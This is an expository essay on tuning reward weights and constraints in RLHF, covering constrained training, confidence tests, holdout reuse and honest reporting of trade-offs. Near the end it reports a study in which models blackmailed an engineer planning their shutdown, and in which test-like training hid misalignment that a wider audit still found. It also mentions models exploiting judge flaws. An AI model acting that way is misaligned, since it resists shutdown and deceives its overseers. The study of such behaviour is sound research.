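The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model in three rounds. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the starting model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's, and human raters also found the final model more helpful. The improvement can't be attributed to the constraint alone, because each round also used new preference data, and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers.

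A narrower experiment compared the first round of constrained training with training under seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. The five most extreme weights improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4's judgments still favored the constrained model. In theory, some fixed weight should produce the same model, so the advantage may come from changing the weight during training, or from gaps between the weights tested, such as the one between 2 and 5.

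### Rewards that are useful only up to a point

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used constraints to stop a model from scoring too high on the components of its reward. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of a conversation. One component measured how closely the line's wording matched that of the real line, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. As training pushed either component up, a separate evaluation score rose at first and then fell. The researchers call the turning point a proxy point.

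Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface to the results of ten training runs and took its highest point as the best pair of values. This pair differed from the proxy points found for each component separately, because the components are correlated. They then trained new models to stay as close as possible to the starting model while hitting each component's target exactly. With an exact target, the multiplier can become negative and push a score back down.

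This version scored higher than training with fixed weights, even though the researchers used ten runs to search for good fixed weights. It also held up better when they trained three times as long, whereas the fixed weights suited the original training time. Another constrained version, which maximized the weighted sum with a ceiling on each component, did worse than the other two, probably because its training was unstable.

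### Thresholds as violation rates

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) makes thresholds easier to interpret by having each constraint score a response 1 if it breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't. The average score is then the share of responses that break the rule, so a threshold of 0.01 allows violations in up to 1% of responses.

They also found that the normalization in GRPO interferes with the multipliers. If the program adds the components before normalizing, raising one multiplier changes the standard deviation used to divide the sum, which changes the strength of every other component. Their method instead normalizes each component first, as GDPO does. The exchange rate then differs from prompt to prompt, but this matters less than with fixed weights because the developer specifies a violation rate and the multiplier adapts.

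The main test was a driving simulator. The researchers required a model with 3 billion parameters to obey three rules in at least 99% of scenes and to make good progress otherwise:

| Training | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Right direction | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 0.651 |
| Equal fixed weights | 90.8% | 66.1% | 90.0% | 0.490 |
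| Fixed weights suited to the starting model | 93.2% | 76.5% | 97.1% | 0.623 |
| Constraints | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.774 |

The constrained model was clearly the best of the four, though only two fixed weightings were tested and a search might have found a better one. It still missed all three thresholds on the test scenes, and left the drivable area seven times as often as the 1% allowed. The test scenes were harder than ordinary ones, which may explain part of the shortfall. An older constrained method based on PPO met the direction threshold (99.4%) and came close on collisions (98.6%), but reached only 89.1% on the drivable area.

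Girgis and colleagues also trained models to solve school mathematics problems in as few words as possible, with constraints on correctness and format. At 1.5 billion parameters, the constrained model answered 71.2% of problems correctly and the GDPO model 62.9%, with responses of almost equal length. At 7 billion, the scores were 88.7% and 76.8%, but the constrained model's responses were twice as long, so part of that gap comes from a different trade-off between correctness and length.

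### Testing the finished model on held-out data

Training a model under a constraint doesn't guarantee that the finished model satisfies it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, therefore add a test. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts before training and returns the trained model only if it passes the test on those prompts. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

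The test computes an upper bound on the model's average cost:

upper bound = average cost + t · s / √n

Here n is the number of held-out prompts, s the standard deviation of the costs, and t a factor that depends on δ, the accepted risk of error. For δ = 0.1 and a large n, t is about 1.28. The model passes if the bound is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0 and a model has an average cost of −0.10 with a standard deviation of 4. On 4,000 prompts, the bound is −0.10 + 0.08 = −0.02, and the model passes. If the same figures came from 1,000 prompts, the bound would be +0.06 and the model would fail.

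A model whose true average cost is too high can pass only if the bound falls below that true average, which happens with probability at most δ. The proof holds for any training procedure that never uses the held-out prompts. It assumes that the average of the sampled costs is normally distributed, which is reasonable for thousands of prompts.

HC-RLHF makes the training constraint stricter by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost, so that the model is more likely to pass the test. The researchers chose two coefficients in that multiple by experiment, but a poor choice would only make the model less helpful or more likely to fail the test.

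In 30 trials with a small model and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 independent trials would all succeed only about 4% of the time, so the result fits the guarantee. However, the trials resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent. In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model once at each of five thresholds. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

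The extra caution did not make the model less helpful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's response more helpful than Safe RLHF's 55 times and less helpful 30 times.

### A threshold for the factuality models

A developer can also apply a threshold to models that already exist. Of the five reward weightings that Chen and colleagues compared, two produced models with a win rate of at least 50%. A developer who requires that win rate and wants the most supported claims would choose the model with λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, which has 32.8 against the other's 29.0. No weighted sum of the reported measures would select this model, because it isn't a supported point.

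The threshold selects it only because the list is short. If the developer may mix models at random, an almost even split between the main model and the one with λ = 0.1 gives 36.7 supported claims at a win rate of 50%. But about half the users would then get their answer from a model with a win rate of 45.7%.

HC-RLHF's rule can change which model the developer chooses. The average win rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the lower bound for the λ = 0.01 model is 50.1% at 90% confidence and 49.6% at 95%. At 95% confidence, only the main model meets the threshold, with a lower bound of 52.2%. The developer therefore has to choose a confidence level as well as a threshold.

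### Why a threshold may be better than a weight

People can discuss a threshold without knowing reinforcement learning. A hospital can say that at most 2% of an assistant's claims may lack support, but it has no way to choose μ. It can write the 2% limit into a contract before training starts, and anyone with the model and a claim checker can later check whether the model complies.

Unlike an effective weight, a threshold also keeps its meaning when the training setup changes. A minimum win rate of 50% is the same requirement for every model and throughout training, and the multiplier adjusts to meet it. If the developer sets the threshold in advance, one training run can replace a grid of weightings, which leaves fewer results to choose from and so reduces selection inflation.

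These advantages depend on the threshold being in units that people can interpret. Safe RLHF sets its threshold on the output of a cost model, and few people could say whether an average of −3 is strict enough. Developers who have several objectives with no natural minimum also still need to weight those objectives against each other.

### Thresholds can be tuned too

A developer can still choose the threshold after seeing the results. In the factuality case, a minimum win rate of 45% selects the model with λ = 0.1, 50% selects the one with λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, and 52% selects the main model. A developer who has seen the table can therefore justify any of the three models by choosing a round number as the threshold.

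Researchers who use constraints do a lot of such tuning. Moskovitz and colleagues found their thresholds with the same evaluation score they used to report results, and thresholds 10% higher or lower did worse. They also built a version that adjusts the thresholds during a single run by repeatedly checking that score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reused the method and picked its threshold after plotting several runs against a reference reward model. Dai and colleagues tightened the limit on average cost from 0 to −3 after the first round.

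Changing a threshold has much the same effect as changing a weight. In *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, looser thresholds produced models that were more helpful but less harmless. A developer who tries five thresholds and keeps the one with the best benchmark score is selecting on the benchmark, just as if they had tried five weights.

The best protection against overfitting to the benchmarks is to choose a threshold for a reason that doesn't depend on the results. A win rate of 50% is such a threshold because it means that training did not make the model less helpful, whereas a proxy point can only be located using the evaluation score.

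### Constraints that hold only on average

If half of a model's responses have a cost of −4 and the other half +3, the average is −0.5, so the model satisfies a limit of zero on average cost even though half of its responses are harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this safety compensation and describes a model whose average cost is below the threshold while nearly half of its responses are unsafe.

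That paper constrains the cost of each response, so that very safe answers can't make up for harmful ones. Training this way reduced the number of unsafe responses. Girgis and colleagues count violations, which also prevents this because an extremely safe response counts the same as one that is just safe enough. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a later method called RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

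The overall violation rate can be low while the rate for one group of users is high. The main factuality model, for example, meets a minimum win rate of 50% on average but not on Factory-Hard. A developer can give each group its own constraint. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) does this for agents that work under different spending limits. Each limit has its own multiplier, which rises when the agent overspends too often at that limit. However, each group then has less data, and testing several thresholds at once makes errors more likely.

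### Constraints on a flawed measure

A constraint applies to a measured score, which can be wrong. The cost model in Safe RLHF classified 95.62% of test responses correctly in the first round but only about 85% in the next two. HC-RLHF has the same weakness, because its guarantee covers the average output of a cost model and does not cover harm that the model fails to detect. The guarantee also assumes that users send prompts like those in the test, but people trying to get around the safeguards will not.

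Constraints can either reduce or increase the exploitation of such flaws. Once a model meets its threshold, the multiplier falls and the incentive to score higher weakens, whereas a fixed weight keeps rewarding higher scores. This is why the constrained models of Moskovitz and colleagues held up under longer training. But while a model is below the threshold, the multiplier keeps growing, and exploiting the judge's flaws may be the easiest way to reach the threshold. A developer can detect this only by using a different measure, ideally human ratings, to check whether the model has met the threshold.

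### Multipliers that oscillate

Suppose constrained training uses the two actions from Qiu and colleagues to maximize the first objective, with a minimum of 0.5 on the second. When the multiplier is below 1, the best policy always takes the action that scores (0.8, 0.2), which violates the constraint, so the multiplier rises. Once it passes 1, the best policy switches to the action that scores (0.2, 0.8), and the multiplier starts to fall. The policy can satisfy the constraint when averaged over time, but each saved model always takes the same action.

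Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, point out that standard methods generally guarantee only that the average over training converges, while developers release the last model. In a simple example with one policy parameter x and one multiplier-like variable y, the updates are

x ← x + αy and y ← y − αx

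Each step multiplies the distance from the solution at (0, 0) by √(1 + α²). With α = 0.1, the distance grows by about 64% over 100 steps, so the pair spirals outward.

Their remedy is to predict the next update and correct each step accordingly. Li and colleagues prove that the last policy then converges to the best one if the policy can be any probability distribution, and close to it for a real network. Developers also limit how large a multiplier can get, and the penalty on drift keeps the policy from switching abruptly. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty, but developers must then choose a number again. They can also save many models during training and release one that meets the thresholds on validation data.

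### Thresholds that no model can meet

The convergence proof assumes that some policy satisfies all the constraints with some margin. A developer who sets thresholds before training can't be sure that such a policy exists. In the factuality case, none of the five trained models achieves both a precision of 70% and a win rate of 50%, though both thresholds sound modest. Mixing the models falls just short, since the most precise mix with a win rate of 50% has a precision of 69.7%.

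If the thresholds are out of reach, the multipliers keep rising and the main objective loses nearly all its influence. The model is then trained on little more than a weighted sum of the constraints, with weights that depend on the step sizes and on how far the model falls short of each threshold. Girgis and colleagues saw something similar when they added the rewards before normalizing. The multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum and the weight on the main objective approached zero, but the model still missed the threshold. Normalizing first brought the model much closer, so the problem in that case was the method.

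A multiplier that keeps rising is a warning that fixed weights don't provide, but the developer can't tell from it whether to train differently or relax a threshold. A result of "No Solution Found" doesn't settle this either, because the test may have failed for lack of data. A developer who then relaxes a threshold is choosing a trade-off after seeing results, and needs fresh data to test the new model.

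## Held-out data for choosing weights

Testing the chosen weights on fresh questions removes the score inflation caused by selection, but it doesn't reveal a flawed judge or a benchmark that is unlike real use. To catch those faults, the developer has to hold out a whole benchmark or measure when choosing weights.

### What each kind of held-out data catches

Held-out questions come from the same collection as the ones that decided the weights, so they catch only luck with particular questions.

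A held-out benchmark is a complete test that the developer doesn't use during development, ideally with a different kind of question. It can catch weights that work well only on the kind of question the developer looked at. The main factuality model won 65.2% of comparisons on LongFact but 47.1% on Factory-Hard. A developer who tested only on LongFact could have added thousands of new LongFact questions without discovering the weakness on Factory-Hard.

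A held-out measure is a judge, claim checker or group of human raters that was not used for scoring during training or selection. It can reveal when a policy exploits errors in the original scorer, as long as the held-out measure makes different errors. Human raters are usually the most independent measure, but also the slowest.

Held-out data doesn't reliably help when none of the scores measure what got worse, as with OpenAI's sycophantic update. It also doesn't show whether the weights would suit another model; finding out requires another training run.

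### A protocol for three objectives

Suppose a developer wants to train a model for precision, detail and helpfulness, and to show that tuned weights work better than equal ones. The steps could be these:

1. Before any training, divide the prompts into 4,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing, and remove near-duplicates across the three sets. Set aside one benchmark with a different kind of question.
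2. Write down the weightings to try and the rule for choosing among them, such as the highest precision among models with a win rate of at least 50%.
3. Train a model with each weighting, score all of them on the validation prompts and apply the rule.
4. Search equally hard for the baseline, with the same number of training runs, the same validation prompts and the same rule.
5. Open the test set and the unseen benchmark once, and score only the two chosen models and the starting model.
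6. Score the same responses again with a second claim checker and a second judge, and have people compare a few hundred pairs.

A baseline with equal weights still has a learning rate and a drift penalty to tune, so if the method with tuned weights gets eight runs, the baseline should get eight as well. A clean test set prevents the inflated scores that would come from tuning only one side on it, but an unequal search would still be unfair. The side with more runs would end up with a better-tuned model, and readers would credit its method for the improvement.

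The developer scores only the chosen models on the test set, because seeing test scores for every candidate could tempt the developer to choose a different one. If the developer adjusts the weights after a disappointing test result, the test set is being used as a validation set.

A small human comparison is enough to catch a collapse. With 300 pairs, a win rate has a standard error of 2.9 points, which is small enough to detect a failure like that of the dialogue model whose output people never preferred to the real line, but too large to detect a drop of 2 points. If the main judge shows a gain but the second judge and the human raters both show a loss, the developer has probably trained the model to suit the main judge.

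### How many prompts it takes

The number of prompts depends on the size of the gap and on whether both models answer the same prompts. Let v be the variance of one model's result on a single prompt, and ρ the correlation between the two models' results on the same prompt. To detect a true gap of d in 80% of cases, with a 5% risk of seeing a gap where none exists, each model has to answer about

n = 2 · v · (1 − ρ) · (2.8/d)²

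prompts. For a win rate near 50%, v is 0.25. For precision, v is 0.04 if the standard deviation across responses is 20 points. A gap of 2 points then takes this many prompts:

| Comparison | Win rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts for each model | 9,800 each | 1,600 each |
| Same prompts, ρ = 0.5 | 4,900 | 800 |
| Same prompts, ρ = 0.8 | 2,000 | 300 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the two models get different verdicts on about one prompt in ten. A paired comparison needs so few prompts because the other nine cancel out. At a correlation of 0.5, the six factuality benchmarks, with 1,768 questions, could reliably detect a gap of 3.7 points in average win rate, but the gap between the two recommended weightings was 2.6 points.

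Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, recommend pairing for machine learning competitions, where the leading entries tend to fail on the same items. The paired test divides the average difference by its own standard error:

t = √n · (average difference per item) / (standard deviation of the differences)

They applied it to a Kaggle contest for predicting the quality of photographs. They compared the leader on the public leaderboard with each of the next nine entries, using 8,400 private test items. After they corrected for the nine comparisons, only the entries ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the leader.

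Adding prompts doesn't reduce random variation between training runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a true difference of 2 points between two weightings takes 16 runs of each, by the same formula. In experiments with classifiers, Fregonara and colleagues estimated that the random seed for the starting parameters accounted for 16% to 28% of the settings' total influence on accuracy, compared with 24% to 32% for the learning rate.

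### The reusable holdout

Using the test set only once wastes data if the developer wants to ask several questions. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed how an analyst can reuse the same held-out data. The analyst has no direct access to the data and sends each question to a program called Thresholdout, which reveals as little about the data as possible.

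The program needs two datasets. The analyst may study the first one freely, and the second is the holdout. Each question asks for an average of scores between 0 and 1, such as a model's precision. The program then does the following:

1. It computes the average on both datasets.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, plus some random noise, it returns the average from the first dataset. The analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
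3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The idea of adding noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that barely depend on any single record. If no answer depends much on any one held-out item, the analyst can't gradually fit a model to those items, even by choosing each question based on earlier answers. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of questions that expose overfitting grows more slowly than the square of the holdout's size.

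In a simulation, Dwork and colleagues gave an analyst 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 attributes and a label chosen at random, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. The analyst kept the attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and built a classifier from the 500 strongest, combined by vote. Its measured accuracy on an ordinary holdout was above 63%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was close to the true one. When 20 of the attributes were related to the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier using Thresholdout.

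For reward weights, the validation set could serve as the first dataset and the test set as the holdout. But the analyst in the simulation checked thousands of attributes, while a developer checks perhaps 25 weightings. The formal guarantee is not useful at that scale. Even with a budget of one, the theorem requires about 33 million held-out prompts to ensure that 75 scores, three for each weighting, are all within 2 points of the truth with 95% confidence. If the developer fixes the 25 weightings in advance, a standard bound gives the same assurance with about 10,000 prompts. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the constants in their proof for direct use, and they used looser ones in the simulation.

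The second method, SparseValidate, suits reward weights better. It returns only yes or no, for example on whether a model meets a limit, and it allows a fixed number of failed checks. The proof counts the possible sequences of answers. After k answers there are at most 2ᵏ sequences, so the analyst's choices can have depended on the holdout in at most that many ways.

Suppose a colleague keeps the test set and tells the developer only whether each candidate passes, and the developer stops at the first pass. The developer reaches a tenth candidate only after nine failures, so the test data can't influence the choice of candidates any more than if the developer had listed all ten beforehand. About 7,500 prompts are enough to put all ten scores within 2 points of their true values with 95% confidence. The colleague has to withhold the scores, though, because the developer could use a near miss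 to work out which way to adjust the weights.

*The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a related method that can test a wider class of hypotheses. The method is meant for the last step before publication, after a researcher has formed hypotheses on other data.

### The Ladder

Competitions have the same problem. Kaggle divides the test set in two, shows scores on one part publicly during the contest, and uses the other part only for the final ranking. That protects the final ranking, but contestants can still overfit to the public scores. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to keep the public scores accurate as well.

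The Ladder remembers the best score so far. When a new entry arrives, it releases the new score only if it beats the old one by a margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, and the contestant learns only that the entry was not clearly better. In the version without any settings to tune, the margin is

s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the new entry and the best one, and n is the number of items. This is one standard error of the paired difference, roughly a test at the 15% significance level.

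If a developer submits the five factuality weightings to the Ladder in the order of their table, with a margin of 1.3 points, the Ladder releases the first win rate, 43.5%. It repeats that figure for the second model, which scored 36.9%, and then releases 54.4% for the third. It repeats 54.4% for the last two, so the developer sees two different numbers instead of five.

Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder with an attack in which someone submits many lists of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each item. With 4,000 hidden answers, the result scored far above 50% on the ordinary leaderboard, although it was no better than guessing on other items. The ordinary leaderboard's error grows with the square root of the number of submissions. The Ladder showed only a small bias, because its worst-case error grows much more slowly, with the cube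 root of a logarithm. On the 1,785 real entries in the photograph contest, the two systems produced nearly the same ranking. Little overfitting had happened there, so the similar rankings show that the Ladder does no harm in an honest contest, and the evidence that it can help comes from the attack.

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who use the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the last one are already running an informal version of the Ladder. This may partly explain why years of test-set reuse distorted the rankings on older image benchmarks so little.

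The Ladder protects less well against overfitting when one contestant has several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of data needed to keep the error within a given bound grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Teams in one company that share their results face much the same problem.

A bigger limitation for choosing reward weights is that the Ladder tracks a single number. With a separate Ladder for each objective, the developer would learn the best precision so far and the best win rate so far, probably from two different models. The Ladder can assess a trade-off only if the developer has already combined the objectives into one score, which requires deciding how much precision a gain in win rate is worth.

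### Pareto Testing

Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, keep the objectives apart. The developer sets limits on some of them and leaves the others free. The method splits the held-out data in two and works as follows:

1. Score every setting on the first part and keep those that are Pareto-optimal.
2. For each remaining setting and each limit, compute a p-value, which is the highest probability that a model breaking the limit would score at least this well by luck. Keep the largest p-value for each setting, and order the settings from the lowest to the highest.
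3. Go through the list in that order on the second part of the data. Accept a setting if its largest p-value there is below δ, the accepted risk of error. Stop at the first failure.
4. Among the accepted settings, choose the one that does best on the free objectives. If several objectives are free, keep the Pareto-optimal ones.

Suppose the five factuality models had the same win rates on both parts of the data, each with a standard error of 1.3 points. The limit is a win rate of at least 50%, and δ is 0.05:

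| λ | μ | Win rate | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 54.4% | 0.0004 | passes |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 51.8% | 0.08 | fails, and testing stops |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 45.7% | – | not tested |
| 0 | 0 | 43.5% | – | not tested |
| 0.01 | 0 | 36.9% | – | not tested |

As with HC-RLHF's rule, only the main model passes at δ = 0.05, and both would pass at δ = 0.1, the value Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues used in their experiments. These p-values assume normally distributed errors. A simple bound without that assumption, applied to the 1,768 questions as one sample, would require a win rate of at least 52.6% at δ = 0.1, which the second model does not reach.

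Every test can use the full δ because testing stops at the first failure. If some settings on the list break the limit, the method can accept one of them only if the first such setting passes its test. The chance of that is at most δ, however many bad settings come after it. A developer who tested all settings regardless of order would normally divide δ by their number. In the original experiments, with 6,480 settings, each test would then have needed a p-value of about 0.000015 or lower.

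With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted setting meets every limit. The same holds for a model that picks one of the accepted settings at random for each prompt. Like HC-RLHF's guarantee, this one covers only the measured score, and it assumes that the test examples are independent draws from the population the model will serve.

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues evaluated Pareto Testing on a text-classification language model that could skip some computation to save time. They allowed the chosen setting to break an accuracy limit at most 10% of the time. Choosing the setting that used the least computation among those that seemed to meet the limit broke it more often than that. Pareto Testing stayed within the 10%, and its settings used less computation than those from the other methods that did so.

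Those settings needed no retraining, so trying 6,480 of them was feasible. The closest equivalent for reward weights is a rewarded soup, because averaging the models' parameters in new proportions needs no further training. Pareto Testing could certify a soup chosen from 66 candidates without a statistical correction for all 66 comparisons.

A later version covers settings that do need retraining. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization*, start from a few trained models and fit a statistical model that predicts the scores of untried weights. They then search for the next weights to train with only where a model would just pass the test. For an error limit of 5%, 5,000 test examples and δ = 0.1, a model passes if its measured error is at most 3.5%. The search concentrates near that threshold because a model with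 a measured error of 6% would fail, while one at 1% would pass but probably does worse than it needs to on the free objective.

One experiment tuned the weight between two terms of a training loss, one for predicting people's income correctly and one for treating men and women alike. The guided search beat the alternatives in almost all of the tests, which also covered image models and text classifiers. In one comparison, 50 evaluations matched a grid of more than 6,000. Fifty reinforcement learning runs of a language model would still be expensive, and these experiments don't show whether the predictions would be as good when the result of each run depends heavily on chance.

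### Unseen benchmarks in practice

When the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, developed its Tülu 3 models in 2024, it used one suite of benchmarks to guide development and kept another unseen. It also removed benchmark questions from the public datasets it trained on. It has since held out benchmarks for its OLMo models too. A held-out suite doesn't stay unseen for long, because the team building the next model already knows where the last one did badly.

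The clearest recent case of a held-out evaluation changing a conclusion comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop their models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where a model has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases, averaged over three such tests.

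The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 generated examples that closely resembled the tests and showed it behaving well. The rate fell only to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the model also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3%. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%, so the problem seemed almost solved, judged by those tests alone.

A separate automated audit covering a much wider range of misbehavior didn't show the same improvement. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on cases like the test is risky, because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. They got better results with a small set of conversations, quite unlike the tests, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. This set reduced misbehavior on the tests as much as a test-like dataset 28 times its size,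 and the resulting model had the best overall score on the audit.

The same pattern appeared in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on test-like dilemmas, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training.

This evidence concerns training on test-like data, not choosing weights, but it shows what kind of holdout can expose overfitting. Only an evaluation of a different type contradicted the good result, which more dilemmas of the same type would have confirmed. The audit also covers only a finite list of failures, and the researchers used an older version of it for these comparisons.

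### The cost of holding data out

Even when each weighting needs its own training run, developers can hold out prompts for choosing weights without adding any runs. They compare the same trained models on different questions, and the only extra work is scoring the validation responses. Held-out prompts are still needed when developers try only a few weightings. On four of the five benchmarks that Fregonara and colleagues studied, three random settings were enough to give test-set tuning a dependable advantage.

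Giving the baseline an equal search can double the number of runs. A developer with enough compute for only eight runs could use four for the tuned model and four for the baseline. The tuned model might then be slightly worse than the best of eight, but the comparison would be fair.

A more serious objection is that splitting makes already small held-out sets smaller. If Chen and colleagues had chosen their weights on half of each factuality benchmark and reported results on the other half, the standard error of the average win rate would have risen from 1.3 to 1.9 points. The split would have removed at most about 0.7 points of inflation from the choice of questions. With only two plausible choices of weights, the reported score would usually have been further from the truth with the split than without it. The case for splitting is that readers can calculate a standard error and allow for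 it, which they can't do for an undescribed search. The main result would still have held, because a win rate of 54.4% would be 2.4 standard errors above 50%.

In this case, the developer could have generated new validation prompts instead of splitting the benchmarks. A language model had written the 7,000 training prompts and could easily have written another thousand. Validation prompts don't need to be as good as test questions. If they are noisy or slightly unrealistic, the developer may pick the second-best weighting, but that weighting's test score is still unbiased.

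Finally, a public benchmark may not be held out at all, because its questions and answers can end up in the text a model is trained on before reward training, as may have happened with MATH-500 and a Qwen model. Models trained with different weightings from the same starting model share most of this advantage, so it distorts comparisons between them less than it distorts their scores. But the comparisons can still be misleading, as the Qwen model's gains from random rewards showed.

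Only developers who control the training data can remove known benchmark questions from it. Others can write new questions or use a test that is newer than the model. Kutasov and colleagues used a newer test, choosing models whose initial training had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models could not have been trained on descriptions of it.

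## What an honest report of the trade-off contains

An announcement can mislead readers even if every number in it is correct. Readers may not know that another weighting produced far more detail, or that the developer chose the weights using the same scores the developer reports. One test of an honest report is whether readers with other priorities could use it to tell which setting they would have chosen and how far to trust that setting's scores.

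Each item in this table exposes a fault that readers could otherwise miss:

| Item in the report | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|
| Reward formula, with each component's scale and normalization | A small weight that has a large influence |
| Every setting tried, with its scores on all objectives | A chosen setting that doesn't suit the reader's purpose |
| The data that decided between settings | Selection inflation |
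| Error bars for both questions and training runs | A difference that is only luck |
| Any scorer used in both training and evaluation | Gains that come from the scorer's errors |
| The tuning that each baseline received | A lead that comes from a longer search |
| The reason for the chosen trade-off, and when the developer fixed it | A threshold picked to suit the results |
| Objectives that got worse or that nobody measured | A cost missing from the headline |

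Chen and colleagues meet the first requirement in their paper on factual answers. They print the reward formula, give the group size (four responses per prompt), and state that their version of GRPO subtracts the group average without dividing by the standard deviation. A reader can work out from these details that the judge's vote was worth the same amount of precision on every prompt, which would not be true with GDPO's normalization.

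Their table of weightings is less complete because it averages the six benchmarks, so someone who only needs biographies can't tell which weighting produces the best ones. If a developer publishes the scores for each response, readers can pick out the questions that resemble their own and apply their own exchange rate or limit.

An honest report identifies the data used to choose between settings, and the term "validation set" is not enough because researchers use it loosely. Some benchmark organizers withhold the official test answers, so researchers often tune and report on the same public validation data. Fregonara and colleagues point out that the published code for three well-known image models labels this data "test" in its output. A plain sentence such as "we chose the weights by these scores" is clearer than either label.

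### Showing what the search contributed

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose a way to report how much a score owes to searching. A developer who has trained models with randomly drawn settings can calculate the best score to expect from any smaller number of tries, n:

expected best score = sum over scores v of v · [(share of scores ≤ v)ⁿ − (share of scores < v)ⁿ]

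The bracket is the probability that v is the highest of n scores drawn from the list. The calculation needs no extra training, but the result tends to be too low because the formula allows the same model to be drawn twice. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed this bias in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* and derived an unbiased estimate, which averages the best score over all sets of n different models.

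With several objectives, it makes sense to follow the winner's other scores as well. If a developer picks the factuality model with the highest win rate among n of the five weightings, the averages are:

| Weightings tried | Win rate of the winner | Its precision | Its supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.5% | 69.3% | 34.9 |
| 2 | 50.8% | 67.7% | 33.3 |
| 3 | 52.8% | 67.7% | 31.7 |
| 5 | 54.4% | 68.1% | 29.0 |

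Someone who tried one of these weightings at random should expect a win rate below 50%, so the claim that training didn't reduce helpfulness depends on the search. Selecting for helpfulness also reduced the number of supported claims by about six per answer. These figures are only illustrative, because Chen and colleagues didn't draw the weightings at random. The scores also come from test questions, so selection somewhat inflates those in the later rows.

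The size of the search can also change which method looks better. In one experiment by Dodge and colleagues, a simple classifier had higher expected accuracy than a neural network when each got fewer than 10 tries, but lower expected accuracy when each got more. If a method wins despite a smaller search, giving it more tries wouldn't change the result. If the winner had the larger search, its lead could come from the method, the search or both.

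The factuality paper compares five models trained by reinforcement learning, each with a different reward weighting, with one model trained by DPO. The search over weightings doesn't explain reinforcement learning's lead, because the model trained for precision alone already beat the DPO model on every measure. Readers can check this only because the paper also reports the less successful weightings.

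Few papers used to give that much information. Dodge and colleagues looked at 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in 2018:

| Reported in the paper | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| How the data was split | 92% |
| Best settings | 74% |
| Validation accuracy | 24% |
| Method of searching | 14% |
| Number of settings tried | 10% |
| Range of values searched | 8% |

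In the surveyed papers, most authors described the winning settings but not the search that produced them. These unreported searches could be long. Dodge and colleagues needed 55 random tries, or 18 days on a graphics processor, before they could expect to match the published score of one reading-comprehension model, whose authors hadn't reported how they tuned it. The surveyed papers are now eight years old, so reporting may have improved.

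### When the developer fixed the trade-off

A developer can write down its rule for choosing a trade-off before seeing the results, to show that they didn't influence the choice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a strict form of this, called preregistration. Evaluators write, review and approve the planned experiments and a draft of the report before they start work on the model. For reward weights, the draft could contain a results table with empty cells and the rule for choosing a row.

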